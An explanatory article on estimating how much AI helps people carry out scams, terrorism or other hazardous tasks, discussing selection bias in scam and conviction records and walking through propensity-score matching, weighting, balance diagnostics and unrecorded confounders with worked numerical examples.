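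Logs are more informative when AI replaces labor that can be counted. For example, a China-based studio used Claude to run thousands of fake profiles on its dating apps. The profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If one worker could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers to send that many. But the logs don't show whether the studio would have hired them or run a smaller scam. The studio did employ some real people, but they can't serve as a comparison group of non-users, because another AI model suggested their replies and they handled different tasks, such as video calls.

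### Crypto scams with payments to AI vendors

Payment records can show the outcomes of scams, which AI companies' logs lack. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, compared scams with visible payments to AI vendors to scams without them. The company's head of cyber threat intelligence presented the results to a US Senate committee in January (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*).

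| | Payments to AI vendors | No visible payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Public ledgers called blockchains record cryptocurrency transactions. Chainalysis searched them for payments from scams to Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, who often operate on the messaging app Telegram. Burns Koven interprets the difference in transfers between scams with and without such payments as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once.

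That may be true, but large operations have more money to spend on tools and would earn more anyway. They also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to find one that went to an AI vendor. As an invented example, suppose large scams earn $5 million each, small ones earn $500,000, and AI has no effect on either. If 60% of the scams with visible AI payments are large, they average $3.2 million. If only 5% of the others are large, they average $725,000. These are almost exactly the figures Chainalysis found, so a difference in size could explain the gap even if AI had no effect.

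The testimony gives another reason to suspect that buyers of scam tools were different from the start. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams. Scams that used social media accounts bought in bulk were 238 times as effective. The buyers were probably professional operations rather than amateurs, since a kit is unlikely to multiply the same scammer's income by 688. The same could be true of scammers who use AI.

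Undetected AI use biases the ratio too. Burns Koven says that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see on a blockchain, and scammers can also use free chatbots. The group with no visible payments therefore contains hidden users. If a share h of that group used AI and earned as much as the visible users, then

average of apparent non-users = h × (average of users) + (1 − h) × (average of true non-users).

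Suppose users earn twice as much as true non-users, and half of the apparent non-users are hidden users. The apparent non-users then earn 1.5 times as much as the true ones on average, so the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. This misclassification makes AI look less useful than it is. The difference in size has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

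The formula also limits how many hidden users could have earned as much as the visible ones. If 22.5% of the apparent non-users earned $3.2 million each, they would account for the group's entire average of about $719,000, and the rest must have earned nothing. So if more than about 22% of the apparent non-users used AI, which seems plausible, these hidden users must have earned less on average than the visible ones. In that case, the $3.2 million figure describes scams that buy specialized tools with cryptocurrency rather than scams that use AI in general.

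Blockchain payments are dated, so Chainalysis could compare each operation's revenue before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. This would remove lasting differences in size between operations, although a scam might buy AI just as it expands for other reasons. Such comparisons would also miss scams that never took any money, because they leave no revenue to trace.

### Terrorists who learned online

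Before chatbots became common, terrorism researchers asked a similar question about the internet. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Gill, Corner and colleagues examined 223 people who had been convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or had died committing it there. They found that 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they planned to do.

Online learning was more common among people who had carried out a lethal attack, but the study did not directly test whether it made plots succeed. Half of the convictions were for supporting activities such as raising money or distributing propaganda, and people who did only those things had less reason to study how to carry out an attack.

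Gill and colleagues also found that online learning was associated with more difficult plots. They compared groups by their odds of having learned online, meaning the number of people who did divided by the number who didn't. These odds were 4.5 times as high for people who plotted against government targets as for those who plotted against civilians. Among people who plotted attacks, they were 3.3 times as high for those planning to use homemade bombs as for the rest. The researchers suggest that people go online because a hard plot requires knowledge they lack. If so, people who learn online may fail more often than others because their plots are harder, even if the internet helps them. The study did not use matching or any other adjustment to separate the effect of learning online from the effect of a plot's difficulty.

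Whittaker's study, *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, covered 231 people and counted a plot as successful if the attack went ahead or the would-be fighter reached the group's territory. It counted people who supported a plot as successful if the plot was. Of the 231 people, 84% had learned or planned online, and 39% of the full sample succeeded. The odds of success for those who had learned or planned online were 0.19 times the odds for the others. These figures imply that about 33% of the online group and 72% of the others succeeded. The risk ratio is therefore about 0.46, which is much less extreme than the odds ratio of 0.19.

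The association remained after Whittaker accounted for whether people acted alone, used encrypted apps or belonged to an online network. Whittaker suggests that some people gave themselves away through careless online activity, or that police can investigate online activity more easily. People who learned online had about four times the odds of already being known to the security services.

Two studies show a similar pattern, though they classify people by where they were radicalized rather than where they learned. *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) covers 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales. Among the attackers, those radicalized mainly online were the least likely to get beyond planning and the most likely to have their plots foiled. GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022) reports that jihadists radicalized offline in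 eight Western countries were three times as likely to complete an attack as those radicalized online.

In the study by Kenyon and colleagues, professionals also rated the people radicalized mainly online as the least willing and able to commit violence. Motivation and ability could therefore explain the failures, so we can't conclude that the internet made these people less capable. However, the professionals made their ratings after conviction and may have been influenced by how the plots turned out.

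Missing records could also create the pattern in Whittaker's study. Whittaker, like Gill and colleagues, recorded "no" when information about online learning was missing. Prosecutors describe online activity in detail in court filings, but most of the people who successfully traveled to join Islamic State never faced charges, so much less is known about them. Suppose 100 people fail and 100 succeed, and 90 in each group learned online. Researchers might find evidence of online learning for 85 of the people who failed but only 60 of those who succeeded.

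| | Failed | Succeeded | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of online learning | 85 | 60 | 41% |
| No evidence found | 15 | 40 | 73% |

Learning online has no effect in this example, but the records show a large negative effect. The same could happen with AI if police find chat histories mainly on the devices of people they arrest.

### Studying only people who got caught

Whittaker deliberately included people who succeeded and escaped arrest, but many crime records contain only people whom the police caught. How this affects a comparison of users and non-users depends on whom the police catch. Suppose 1,000 AI users and 1,000 non-users attempt a fraud, and AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. Police catch half of those who fail in either group and half of the non-users who succeed, but only a quarter of the users who succeed, because AI also helps them avoid detection.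 Among those caught, about 11% of users and 10% of non-users would have succeeded, so a comparison based on these records would greatly underestimate AI's effect.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 200 | 100 |
| Succeeded and got caught | 50 | 50 |
| Failed and got caught | 400 | 450 |
| Success rate among those caught | 11% | 10% |

In the conviction records, AI appears to make almost no difference. The odds ratio makes it possible to calculate the size of the distortion. Write c for the chance of getting caught, with S for success, F for failure, U for users and N for non-users. Then

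odds ratio among those caught = true odds ratio × (c_SU × c_FN) / (c_SN × c_FU).

Here, the true odds ratio is 2.25 and the second factor is 0.5, so the odds ratio in the records is about 1.13.

If police catch successful offenders less often than failed ones, but AI doesn't affect either group's chance of getting caught, the second factor is 1 and the odds ratio is correct. It is also correct if using AI changes everyone's chance of getting caught by the same proportion. The odds ratio is biased when AI changes that chance by different proportions for successful and failed offenders. Researchers can rarely check this, because they would need to know about the offenders who got away.

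Terrorist plots often fail because the plotters are caught. Someone could learn useful skills online and still do worse because the police noticed. AI could also both teach users skills and make them more likely to be caught, since Anthropic sometimes shares its findings with the authorities. But a person who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer leaves no company logs, so convictions that begin with such logs will not include these users.

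## How does matching work, and what do balance checks measure?

Hack The Box and Chainalysis compared everyone they classed as an AI user with everyone else. Matching compares users only with non-users who resemble them. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) uses the term for several methods, some of which select similar non-users and some of which give them more weight. All of them have a design stage, in which researchers build the comparison group without looking at anyone's results, and an analysis stage, in which they compare the results. Because researchers can't see the results during the design stage, they can't keep trying different comparison groups until they get the answer they want.

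Suppose 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users attempt a proxy task. Without AI, experienced people succeed 30% of the time and beginners 5%. AI multiplies both rates by 1.2.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced people | 252 of 700 succeed (36%) | 90 of 300 succeed (30%) |
| Beginners | 18 of 300 succeed (6%) | 35 of 700 succeed (5%) |
| Everyone | 270 of 1,000 succeed (27%) | 125 of 1,000 succeed (12.5%) |

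The raw risk ratio is 27 / 12.5 = 2.16, although the true ratio is 1.2 for everyone. The rest of the gap comes from experience, which the researchers in this example have recorded.

### Choosing traits recorded before AI use

Stuart advises researchers to match on every trait known to affect both the choice and the result, and to lean toward including doubtful ones, because leaving out a confounder can cause a large bias, while including a useless trait usually reduces precision only slightly. Some studies have matched on 50 or even 100 traits. Matching on only a few convenient traits, such as age and sex, generally works badly. In a small sample, researchers should give priority to traits that predict success.

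For a hacking contest, useful traits to match on might include the challenges a person solved in earlier contests, years since their first contest (tenure), formal training, occupation, team size and how many hours they had set aside for the contest before it began. For a laboratory proxy task, they might include degrees, months of practical experience and whether the person had done similar work before. For scams, Chainalysis could use each operation's revenue and number of transfers before its first visible payment to an AI vendor.

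All of these variables need to describe what the person was like before AI could have had an effect. Final rank doesn't meet this requirement, as the NeuroGrid results showed. Prompt counts don't either, because they measure AI use itself. Every non-user has a count of zero, so no user who sent a prompt could be matched to a non-user.

Matching on hours spent during the contest has the same problem, though it looks safer. If AI lets someone finish in five hours what would have taken ten, matching on hours pairs that person with a non-user who gave up after five.

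Matching on past solves can be misleading if AI helped with them. Someone who has used AI since 2024 may have needed it for some of their 2025 solves. Matching on those solves would pair them with a more skilled non-user and hide part of AI's effect. Solves from before the person first used AI avoid this problem, but they may be years old and not reflect recent practice. Researchers also need to know when each person started using AI to identify those earlier solves.

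### Propensity scores and overlap

Exact matching compares experienced users only with experienced non-users, and beginners only with beginners. Matches soon become scarce as traits are added, because even ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 possible combinations. Stuart describes a 1947 study by Chapin that began with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, but found only 23 pairs that matched exactly on six traits.

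Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983 as a way around this. It reduces all the recorded traits to one number, the probability of using AI:

e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x)

In the example, 700 of the 1,000 experienced people use AI, so their score is 0.7. The beginners' score is 0.3. With more traits, researchers have to estimate the score, usually by logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of using AI as a weighted sum of the traits:

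log[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Matching on one score can replace matching on many traits because, among people with the same score, users and non-users have the same mix of traits. Suppose 100 busy experts and 200 novices with free time all have a score of 0.4. Then 40 of the experts and 80 of the novices use AI, and 60 experts and 120 novices don't. Experts make up a third of both users and non-users, so the two groups are comparable even though each contains different kinds of people.

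Once they have the scores, researchers check overlap by comparing how the scores are spread among users and non-users, and they often drop people outside the shared range. Dropping non-users doesn't harm an estimate of the effect on users, but dropping users changes whose effect is being estimated. Stuart suggests defining the excluded group by one or two traits where possible. Readers can understand a sample described as "amateurs only" more easily than one described as "scores below 0.83".

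Overlap can also be too thin to be useful. If 950 of 1,000 professionals use AI, the estimate of how those 950 would do without it has to come from the other 50. *Incremental Propensity Score Interventions* (Choi, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where some patients almost always or almost never get a drug, so estimates rest on unstable extrapolation. Choi instead estimates what would happen if each person's probability of treatment shifted by a set amount. For AI, this would mean estimating how success would change if everyone became somewhat more likely to use it, which doesn't require estimating how professionals would do if none of them used AI.

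### Matching and weighting

When exact matches are scarce, researchers can use coarsened exact matching, which matches people on broader categories, such as "one to three years of experience" instead of a number of months. If the categories are too broad, users may still be more experienced than non-users within each one. Researchers can also use nearest-neighbor matching, which pairs each user with the closest non-user, measured either by propensity score or by a distance calculated from the traits themselves. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, adjusts for how much the traits vary and how strongly they are correlated. Stuart reports that it works well with fewer than about eight traits but less well with many.

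A user's nearest neighbor may still be very different from that user. In the example, 700 users are experienced, but only 300 non-users are. If a researcher pairs each of the 1,000 users with a different non-user, at least 400 experienced users are paired with beginners. The matched sample then contains all 2,000 people, so the ratio is still 2.16.

To prevent such pairs, researchers can set a caliper, the largest difference they will accept within a pair. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* gives the common recommendation of 0.2 standard deviations of the log odds of using AI. In the example, a caliper would leave 300 experienced pairs and 300 beginner pairs. The ratio would be the correct 1.2, but the difference in success rates would be 3.5 percentage points instead of the 4.5 that AI adds for all users, because the caliper would drop 400 of the people AI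 helped most.

Researchers can keep all the users by matching one non-user to several users. Each experienced non-user would then be matched to 2.33 users on average. Stuart advises tracking how often each non-user is matched, since the estimate may depend on just a few people.

Weighting achieves the same thing without forming pairs. To estimate the effect on users, researchers give each user a weight of 1 and each non-user a weight equal to the odds of using AI:

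w = e(x) / (1 − e(x))

An experienced non-user gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and a beginner gets 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The 300 experienced non-users now count as 700 people and the 700 beginners as 300, matching the users' mix of experience. The non-users' weighted success rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%. The users' rate is 27%, which is 27 / 22.5 = 1.2 times as high.

Weighting users by 1 / e(x) and non-users by 1 / (1 − e(x)) estimates a different effect, the average effect on everyone in the sample. These weights make both groups resemble the whole sample, which is half experienced and half beginners, and the difference between them is then 3.5 points. Hurwitz, Rathnayaka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics* that two analyses can both use propensity scores and still estimate different effects.

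A poorly estimated score does more damage in weighting than in matching. A professional who doesn't use AI and has a true score of 0.95 should get a weight of 19, but gets 49 if the model estimates the score as 0.98. Matching might select the same person either way, because the ranking of scores may barely change. Some researchers cap large weights to limit the damage, but Stuart found little guidance on where to set the cap.

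### What the balance measures measure

After matching or weighting, researchers check whether the groups have become similar. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference, which Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, defines for each trait as

d = (mean among users − mean among non-users) / √[(variance among users + variance among non-users) / 2]

Dividing by the standard deviation puts years of experience and number of past solves on the same scale. In the example, 70% of users and 30% of non-users are experienced. The variance of a yes-or-no trait with share p is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 in both groups, so the standard deviation is 0.458 and d = 0.4 / 0.458 = 0.87. After weighting, both shares are 70% and d is 0.

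A common rule of thumb treats a trait as balanced if d is between −0.1 and 0.1. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) notes that researchers have not agreed on this threshold and that the acceptable gap probably depends on how strongly the trait predicts the result. In the example, if imperfect matching left 65.4% of the non-users experienced, compared with 70% of the users, d would be just under 0.1, which passes. But having fewer experienced non-users would lower their success rate from 22.5% to 21.35%, so the estimated ratio would be 1.26, overstating the 20% gain from AI by about a third.

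Groups with equal averages can also be very different. Suppose half of the users have no experience and half have ten years, while half of the non-users have four years and half have six. The average is five years in both groups, so d is 0. Suppose also that, without AI, the success rate is 2% for people with no experience, 4% for those with four years, 8% for those with six and 30% for those with ten. The users would then succeed 16% of the time and the non-users 6%, even if AI didn't help at all.

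The variance ratio, which is the variance among users divided by the variance among non-users, would reveal this. It should be close to 1, and here it is 25. Stuart cites a guideline that the ratio should be between 0.5 and 2, and d within 0.25 of zero, before anyone trusts a regression to remove the remaining differences. The variance ratio is of little use for yes-or-no traits. In the main example, it is exactly 1 before weighting, even though the groups are badly unbalanced at that point.

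Austin tested these measures on simulated data in which the treatment had no effect. In one simulation, the chance of treatment depended on two traits and their product, but the propensity model left out the product. After matching, both traits looked well balanced, with average differences of 0.04, but the average difference for the product was 0.45 and the variance ratio for each trait was 0.65. Matching with this model produced a false effect of 0.35, compared with only 0.02 with the correct model.

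Austin then used records of heart patients who did or didn't receive a statin to show how to act on such warnings. Matching produced 2,430 pairs and reduced the largest standardized mean difference from 0.91 to 0.03, but six of the 11 variance ratios were still further from 1 than chance would normally explain. Austin let the model fit curves instead of straight lines for six traits and matched again, after which ten of the 11 ratios lay between 0.93 and 1.03. Researchers can repeat this cycle as often as they like, provided they haven't looked at the results, but it won't show whether the groups also match on traits that nobody recorded.

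### Why significance tests are poor balance checks

Many researchers have instead checked balance with a significance test, taking a "not significant" difference as a sign that the groups match. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings about Causal Inference*, showed that this can be badly misleading. They compared 428 students at a school that had adopted a reform with 434 at a school that had not. The two groups' earlier math scores differed, with a t-statistic of 3.7. The researchers then discarded students from the second school at random, which could not make the schools more alike on average. The t-statistic still fell to 1.6, below the value of about 2 usually required for significance.

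A t-statistic depends on sample size because it divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which grows as the sample shrinks. Suppose 70% of users and 65% of non-users are experienced. With 1,000 people in each group, the t-statistic is 2.4 and the difference is statistically significant, but with 100 in each, it is 0.8 and the difference is not significant. The standardized mean difference is 0.11 in both cases, and the imbalance would cause the same bias.

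Some statisticians defend the tests by arguing that a smaller sample also makes the estimate of the effect less certain. Stuart replies that this trades one kind of error for another, since a wider margin of error doesn't remove bias from the estimate.

Sample size affects how to interpret a standardized mean difference. In a randomized trial with n people in each group, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about √(2/n). If Hack The Box matched each of its 120 AI teams with one human-only team, the standard deviation would be 0.13. The difference on any given trait would then exceed the 0.1 threshold about 44% of the time, even if a coin flip had decided which teams used AI. Austin found that with 100 matched pairs, differences between −0.23 and 0.23 on one trait were consistent with a correct propensity model. A large difference in a small study may therefore be due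 to chance rather than an incorrect propensity model, but it will still distort that study's estimate.

### The dispute over propensity-score matching

A dispute about propensity scores centers on how much this kind of bad luck matters. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that matching on the score imitates a less precise experiment than matching on the traits themselves. In the earlier example, busy experts and novices with free time had the same score. If a researcher pairs them at random, four pairs in nine will contain an expert and a novice. The groups are similar on average, as in an experiment that assigns everyone by coin flip. Matching on the traits would pair experts with experts, as in an experiment that first forms identical pairs and then flips a coin within each.

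King and Nielsen also claim, more surprisingly, that stricter matching on the score can make balance worse. Once the groups have similar scores, the remaining differences in score are only weakly related to differences in traits, so discarding the pairs with the largest score differences amounts to discarding people at random. In their example, each group has one man and one woman, so the groups are perfectly balanced. Half the time, removing one person at random from each group leaves a man in one and a woman in the other.

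King and Nielsen found this pattern in two published studies and in almost all of more than 20 unpublished data sets. One of the published studies covered 3,141 Kenyans, 1,347 of whom had taken part in civic education. By their measure, matching on the score made the imbalance worse than in the original data, and each tighter caliper made it worse still. Matching on the traits steadily reduced the imbalance.

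They also argue that imbalance lets researchers pick the answer they want. In simulated data where the true effect was 2, they fitted 512 regression models to each matched sample and kept the largest estimate, as a researcher hoping for a large effect might. As matching on the score became stricter, the resulting bias first fell and then rose greatly.

Wan replies that the mismatches are due to chance and cancel out. The expert is the user in half of the mismatched expert-novice pairs and the non-user in the other half. King and Nielsen measured imbalance by the average distance from each person to the nearest person in the other group. This distance is never negative, so opposite mismatches can't cancel. It also grows as people leave the sample, because the nearest remaining person is farther away. Wan simulated 5,000 samples of 1,500 people and matched them with increasingly strict calipers.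 With calipers stricter than the usual 0.2, large imbalances became more common in individual samples, but the average standardized mean difference and the average bias stayed near zero. Wan also points out that keeping the largest of 512 estimates would bias any study, including a randomized trial.

In the Kenyan data, whether matching appears to improve balance depends on the measure. IQSS's *PSM paradox*, a software guide, repeats the match and lists the standardized mean differences before and after. The largest difference for any single trait fell from 0.36 to below 0.1, and nearly all the others fell too, so the first match improved balance by this measure. King and Nielsen, however, say that other measures, including differences in averages, led them to essentially the same conclusions. When IQSS then discarded the pairs with the largest differences in score, its overall measure of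 balance got worse. The guide concludes that researchers need not abandon the method but should check balance before adding a caliper.

Both sides are partly right. A researcher with records from one contest gets one matched sample, so it doesn't help much that an excess of experts among the users would average out over thousands of imaginary contests. But the excess is just as likely to occur among the non-users, which makes it noise rather than bias, and a researcher who chooses the regression model in advance can't pick the largest estimate. Neither side sees any reason to keep discarding people once the groups are balanced. King and Nielsen also accept other uses of the score, including weighting, so their criticism doesn't apply to the weighted estimate of 1.2.

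Their advice to match on the traits instead would worsen a different problem, according to *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019). This problem arises when each non-user can be in only one pair. The shortage of experienced non-users in the example is a simple case, and sorting people by more traits can only create more shortages.

The order of matching also affects the result, because a user matched early may take the non-user whom a later user needed. In *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) warn that analysts who match in random order can rerun the procedure until they like the result. In practice, few researchers take much care over matching. Of 230 applied studies that King and Nielsen examined, only 6% went back and forth between matching and checking balance.

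### Comparing results with two models

Researchers should look at who succeeded only after settling on a comparison group. They can then compare the two groups' success rates, though *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends combining propensity scores with regression where appropriate. One way to do this is doubly robust estimation, which uses a propensity model to predict who uses AI and an outcome model to predict who would succeed without it. The estimate is correct in large samples if either model is right, provided the recorded traits include all the confounders.

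Let m(x) be the outcome model's prediction for a person with traits x. For n₁ users, the estimated success rate without AI is

(1/n₁) × [sum of m(x) over users + sum of w × (Y − m(x)) over non-users]

The first sum is the outcome model's estimate. The second corrects that estimate, using the weighted non-users to measure the model's error.

Suppose the outcome model ignores experience and predicts 12.5% for everyone. This is 17.5 points too low for experienced non-users and 7.5 points too high for beginners. With the correct weights, these groups count as 700 and 300 people, so the average correction is 0.7 × 17.5 − 0.3 × 7.5 = 10 points, which raises the estimate to the correct 22.5%. If the outcome model is right instead, its errors average zero within each group, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both models ignore experience, every weight is 1, the errors cancel, and the estimate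 stays at 12.5%.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Estimated success without AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22.5% | 1.2 |
| Ignores experience | Right | 22.5% | 1.2 |
| Right | Ignores experience | 22.5% | 1.2 |
| Ignores experience | Ignores experience | 12.5% | 2.16 |

The outcome model and the model of who uses AI could both be wrong, since a researcher who misjudges how experience affects success may also misjudge how it affects the choice to use AI. Using an outcome model alone is riskier. Stuart reports that linear regression can increase the bias when the groups differ greatly and the true relationship is moderately curved. When few non-users are experienced, the regression estimates how experienced non-users would perform by extending a line fitted mostly to beginners.

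### Rare successes

All these methods work poorly when almost everyone fails. On the imagined hazardous task from earlier, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI and four in 1,000 succeed with it. A researcher with 1,000 well-matched pairs can expect about four users and one non-user to succeed. Both people fail in the other 995 or so pairs, which help show that success is rare but provide almost no information about whether AI multiplies the chance of success by one, two or four. If AI made no difference, at least four of five successes would still be among users about 19% of the time.

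Small matching choices can then change the estimate. If one of the four successful users falls outside the caliper, the ratio drops from 4 to 3. If the one successful non-user is matched to three users, that success counts three times and the ratio drops to 1.33.

Having few successes also limits the outcome model. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* cites a rule of thumb that a regression needs ten events for every trait it includes, so five successes are too few for even one trait. Propensity scores help because they model the choice to use AI, which is common. By the same rule, 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users are enough for about 100 traits. The researcher could balance all 100 traits and still have only five successes to compare. At these rates, the researcher would need about 10,000 matched pairs to expect 50 successes.

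## What happens when skill and motivation are not recorded?

Matching can make users and non-users alike on every recorded trait but still leave them very different on an unrecorded one. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people attempting a proxy task, everyone has the same recorded traits, such as age and job title, but half are highly driven and half aren't. Without AI, the driven people succeed 30% of the time and the others 5%. AI multiplies both rates by 1.2, to 36% and 6%.

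Suppose that 80% of the driven people and 20% of the others use AI, or the reverse:

| | 80% of driven people use AI | 20% of driven people use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 driven, 200 others | 200 driven, 800 others |
| Non-users | 200 driven, 800 others | 800 driven, 200 others |
| Users who succeed | 288 + 12 = 300 (30%) | 72 + 48 = 120 (12%) |
| Non-users who succeed | 60 + 40 = 100 (10%) | 240 + 10 = 250 (25%) |
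| Risk ratio | 3.0 | 0.48 |

AI appears to triple the chance of success in one case and halve it in the other, although its true effect is the same in both.

Every balance check passes both times. Since everyone has the same recorded traits, everyone gets a propensity score of 0.5, every recorded trait has a standardized mean difference of 0, and any user is a perfect match for any non-user. If the researchers could record drive, its standardized mean difference would be 1.5 or −1.5, which is 15 times the usual threshold in size. Matching balances only the traits researchers match on and traits correlated with them.

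The ratio in the records is the product of two others:

observed ratio = true ratio for users × (users' success without AI / non-users' success without AI)

In the example, this gives 1.2 × 25/10 = 3.0 and 1.2 × 10/25 = 0.48.

### Early adopters and people who need help

Skilled people often try new tools early, while struggling people look for help, so comparing users with non-users can overstate or understate how much AI helps. Both patterns appeared in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), which surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to government records. Among otherwise similar workers in the same occupation, those with more experience were less likely to have used ChatGPT for work, by 0.6 percentage points for each extra year. But users had earned slightly more than their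 colleagues before ChatGPT arrived, which the researchers interpret as a sign that more able workers were more likely to adopt it.

These two patterns partly offset each other. Within an occupation, someone who earned twice as much as a colleague was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. Among workers of the same age, experience, wealth and sex, the difference was 5.7 points. Adjusting for one trait can make an estimate worse if another trait was offsetting it. Suppose users' inexperience lowers their success without AI by 4 points, while their greater ability raises it by 5. The raw gap between users and non-users then overstates AI's effect by 1 point, and adjusting for experience alone increases that error to 5 points.

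The survey ran from November 2023 to January 2024, so it describes early adopters. Other studies find that people with less experience or more pressure use AI more. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program and found that students and less experienced programmers were the most likely to use AI. *Predicting ChatGPT Use in Assignments* (2025) reports that students seem to rely on ChatGPT more in subjects where they have less interest or ability, although strong students approve of using it too. *Quantifying Perception-Based Student Success with Generative AI* (2025) cites research by Abbas and colleagues in which students with heavier workloads and tighter deadlines used ChatGPT more.

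For hazardous and proxy tasks, the likely direction of the bias depends on what using AI involves. People who enter a team of AI agents in a hacking contest need money and technical skill, so they are probably stronger than average. A free chatbot requires neither, so more of its users may be people who are stuck.

The direction of the bias can also depend on whether researchers compare people or individual attempts. An expert may have an excellent AI agent but use it only on the challenges that look hardest. If researchers compare people, the expert's skill makes AI look more useful than it is, but if they compare attempts, AI may look useless because the expert tried it only on those challenges.

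### How different hidden traits affect the estimate

"Drive" in the example could stand for several traits, which don't all cause the same problem. Skill at the task is the most familiar confounder because it raises success without AI. It may also change how much AI helps, but the evidence is mixed. In the Danish survey, workers were about twice as likely to expect AI to save experts less time as to expect it to save them more. But Humlum and Vestergaard also cite a study by Otis and colleagues in which high-performing entrepreneurs in Kenya gained more from an AI assistant than others did.

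Skill at using AI is different because, by itself, it doesn't help someone working without AI. Suppose everyone would succeed 10% of the time without AI. With AI, the half who are good at using it would succeed 20% of the time, and the other half 12%. If only the skilled half use AI, the gap between users and non-users is 10 points, which is the correct effect on users, but the average effect on everyone is 6 points. People who are good with AI may also be good at the task, as Tang and colleagues found among contestants, and then the estimate of the effect on users is biased.

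Persistence makes people more likely to succeed and gives them more time to start using AI. If people have a 5% chance of turning to AI in each hour of work, about 10% of those who quit after two hours will have used it, compared with 87% of those who keep going for 40 hours. Persistent people would be overrepresented among users even if they were no more interested in AI than anyone else, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. AI might help them less than it helps less persistent people, because an agent that works through the night can make up for some of the persistence others lack.

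Intent to cause harm can bias a comparison based on records of real crimes, but not one between contestants in an ordinary hacking contest, where the targets are there to be attacked and intent doesn't vary. Determined offenders may avoid AI companies' models because they expect the companies to report them. They then count as non-users, and the comparison understates uplift. It also understates uplift if researchers count everyone who asked a chatbot about a dangerous subject as a user, since many were only curious and never tried to do anything harmful. Intent can also reduce how much AI helps, because models may refuse requests that reveal it.

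Money pays for better AI, but also for equipment, training and staff, so ignoring it will usually overstate uplift. Expert collaborators also raise success, but they could make people either more or less likely to use AI, so ignoring them could bias the estimate in either direction. A team that can ask an expert may gain little from a chatbot, but in laboratory work money may increase AI's benefit, because good advice is of little use to someone who can't afford the equipment to follow it.

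### Proxies for skill and motivation

Researchers who can't measure skill or drive directly can use a proxy, a recorded trait that tends to go with the unrecorded one. Past performance is a natural choice because doing well usually takes both skill and effort. Suppose the researchers in the first example obtain results from a contest held before anyone used AI, in which most driven people did well and most of the others did badly. The table shows the ratio they would get after adjusting for those results if 80% of driven people and 20% of the others use AI.

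| People whom the earlier results classify correctly | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin flip) | 3.0 |
| 80% | 2.15 |
| 90% | 1.67 |
| 95% | 1.43 |
| 100% | 1.2 |

In this example, a more accurate proxy always reduces the bias, but even a proxy that is right about 95% of people leaves an apparent gain of 43%, more than twice the true gain of 20%. A proxy that seems sensible can also miss the difference that matters. In the Danish data, ChatGPT use was correlated with earnings but not with school grades, so matching users and non-users on grades would have done little to remove the difference that showed up in earnings.

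Past performance must be measured before a person starts using AI, but non-users have no starting date. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, had this problem with Twitter settings that were on by default. They couldn't measure activity in the week before a user switched a setting off, because users who left it on had no equivalent week. They relied largely on lifetime totals, which the setting may have affected. One solution is to use the same date for everyone, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with workers' records from 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

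Hours spent on the task are an imperfect proxy for persistence because AI can change them. Suppose users and non-users are equally persistent by nature, and that people who work for at least ten hours succeed 30% of the time, while those who stop sooner succeed 5% of the time. Without AI, 40% of people would reach ten hours, and AI's only effect is to raise that share to 60% among users by keeping people from giving up.

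| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Worked at least ten hours | 30% succeed | 30% succeed |
| Stopped sooner | 5% succeed | 5% succeed |
| Everyone | 20% succeed | 15% succeed |

AI raises the success rate by a third, but comparing users and non-users who worked the same number of hours gives a success ratio of 1. Adjusting for hours worked removes AI's entire effect because AI affected success only by changing how long people worked. Adjusting for the hours people had planned to work would avoid this problem.

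Measuring plans and intentions depends on people answering honestly. Contestants may honestly report how much they want to win, but someone planning a crime has good reason to lie. It also matters which intention researchers ask about. *Unobservable, but Unimportant?* (Caliendo, Mahlstedt and Mitnik, 2017) used a survey that asked newly unemployed people in Germany how likely they were to join a job program. Of those who later entered long-term training, 55% had rated the likelihood at 7 or more out of 10, compared with 31% of those who joined no program. Contestants' answers about how likely they are to use AI would probably predict AI use just as well, but they might reveal little about how well the contestants would do without it. Adjusting for such an answer can make the bias worse.

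### How adjustment can amplify hidden bias

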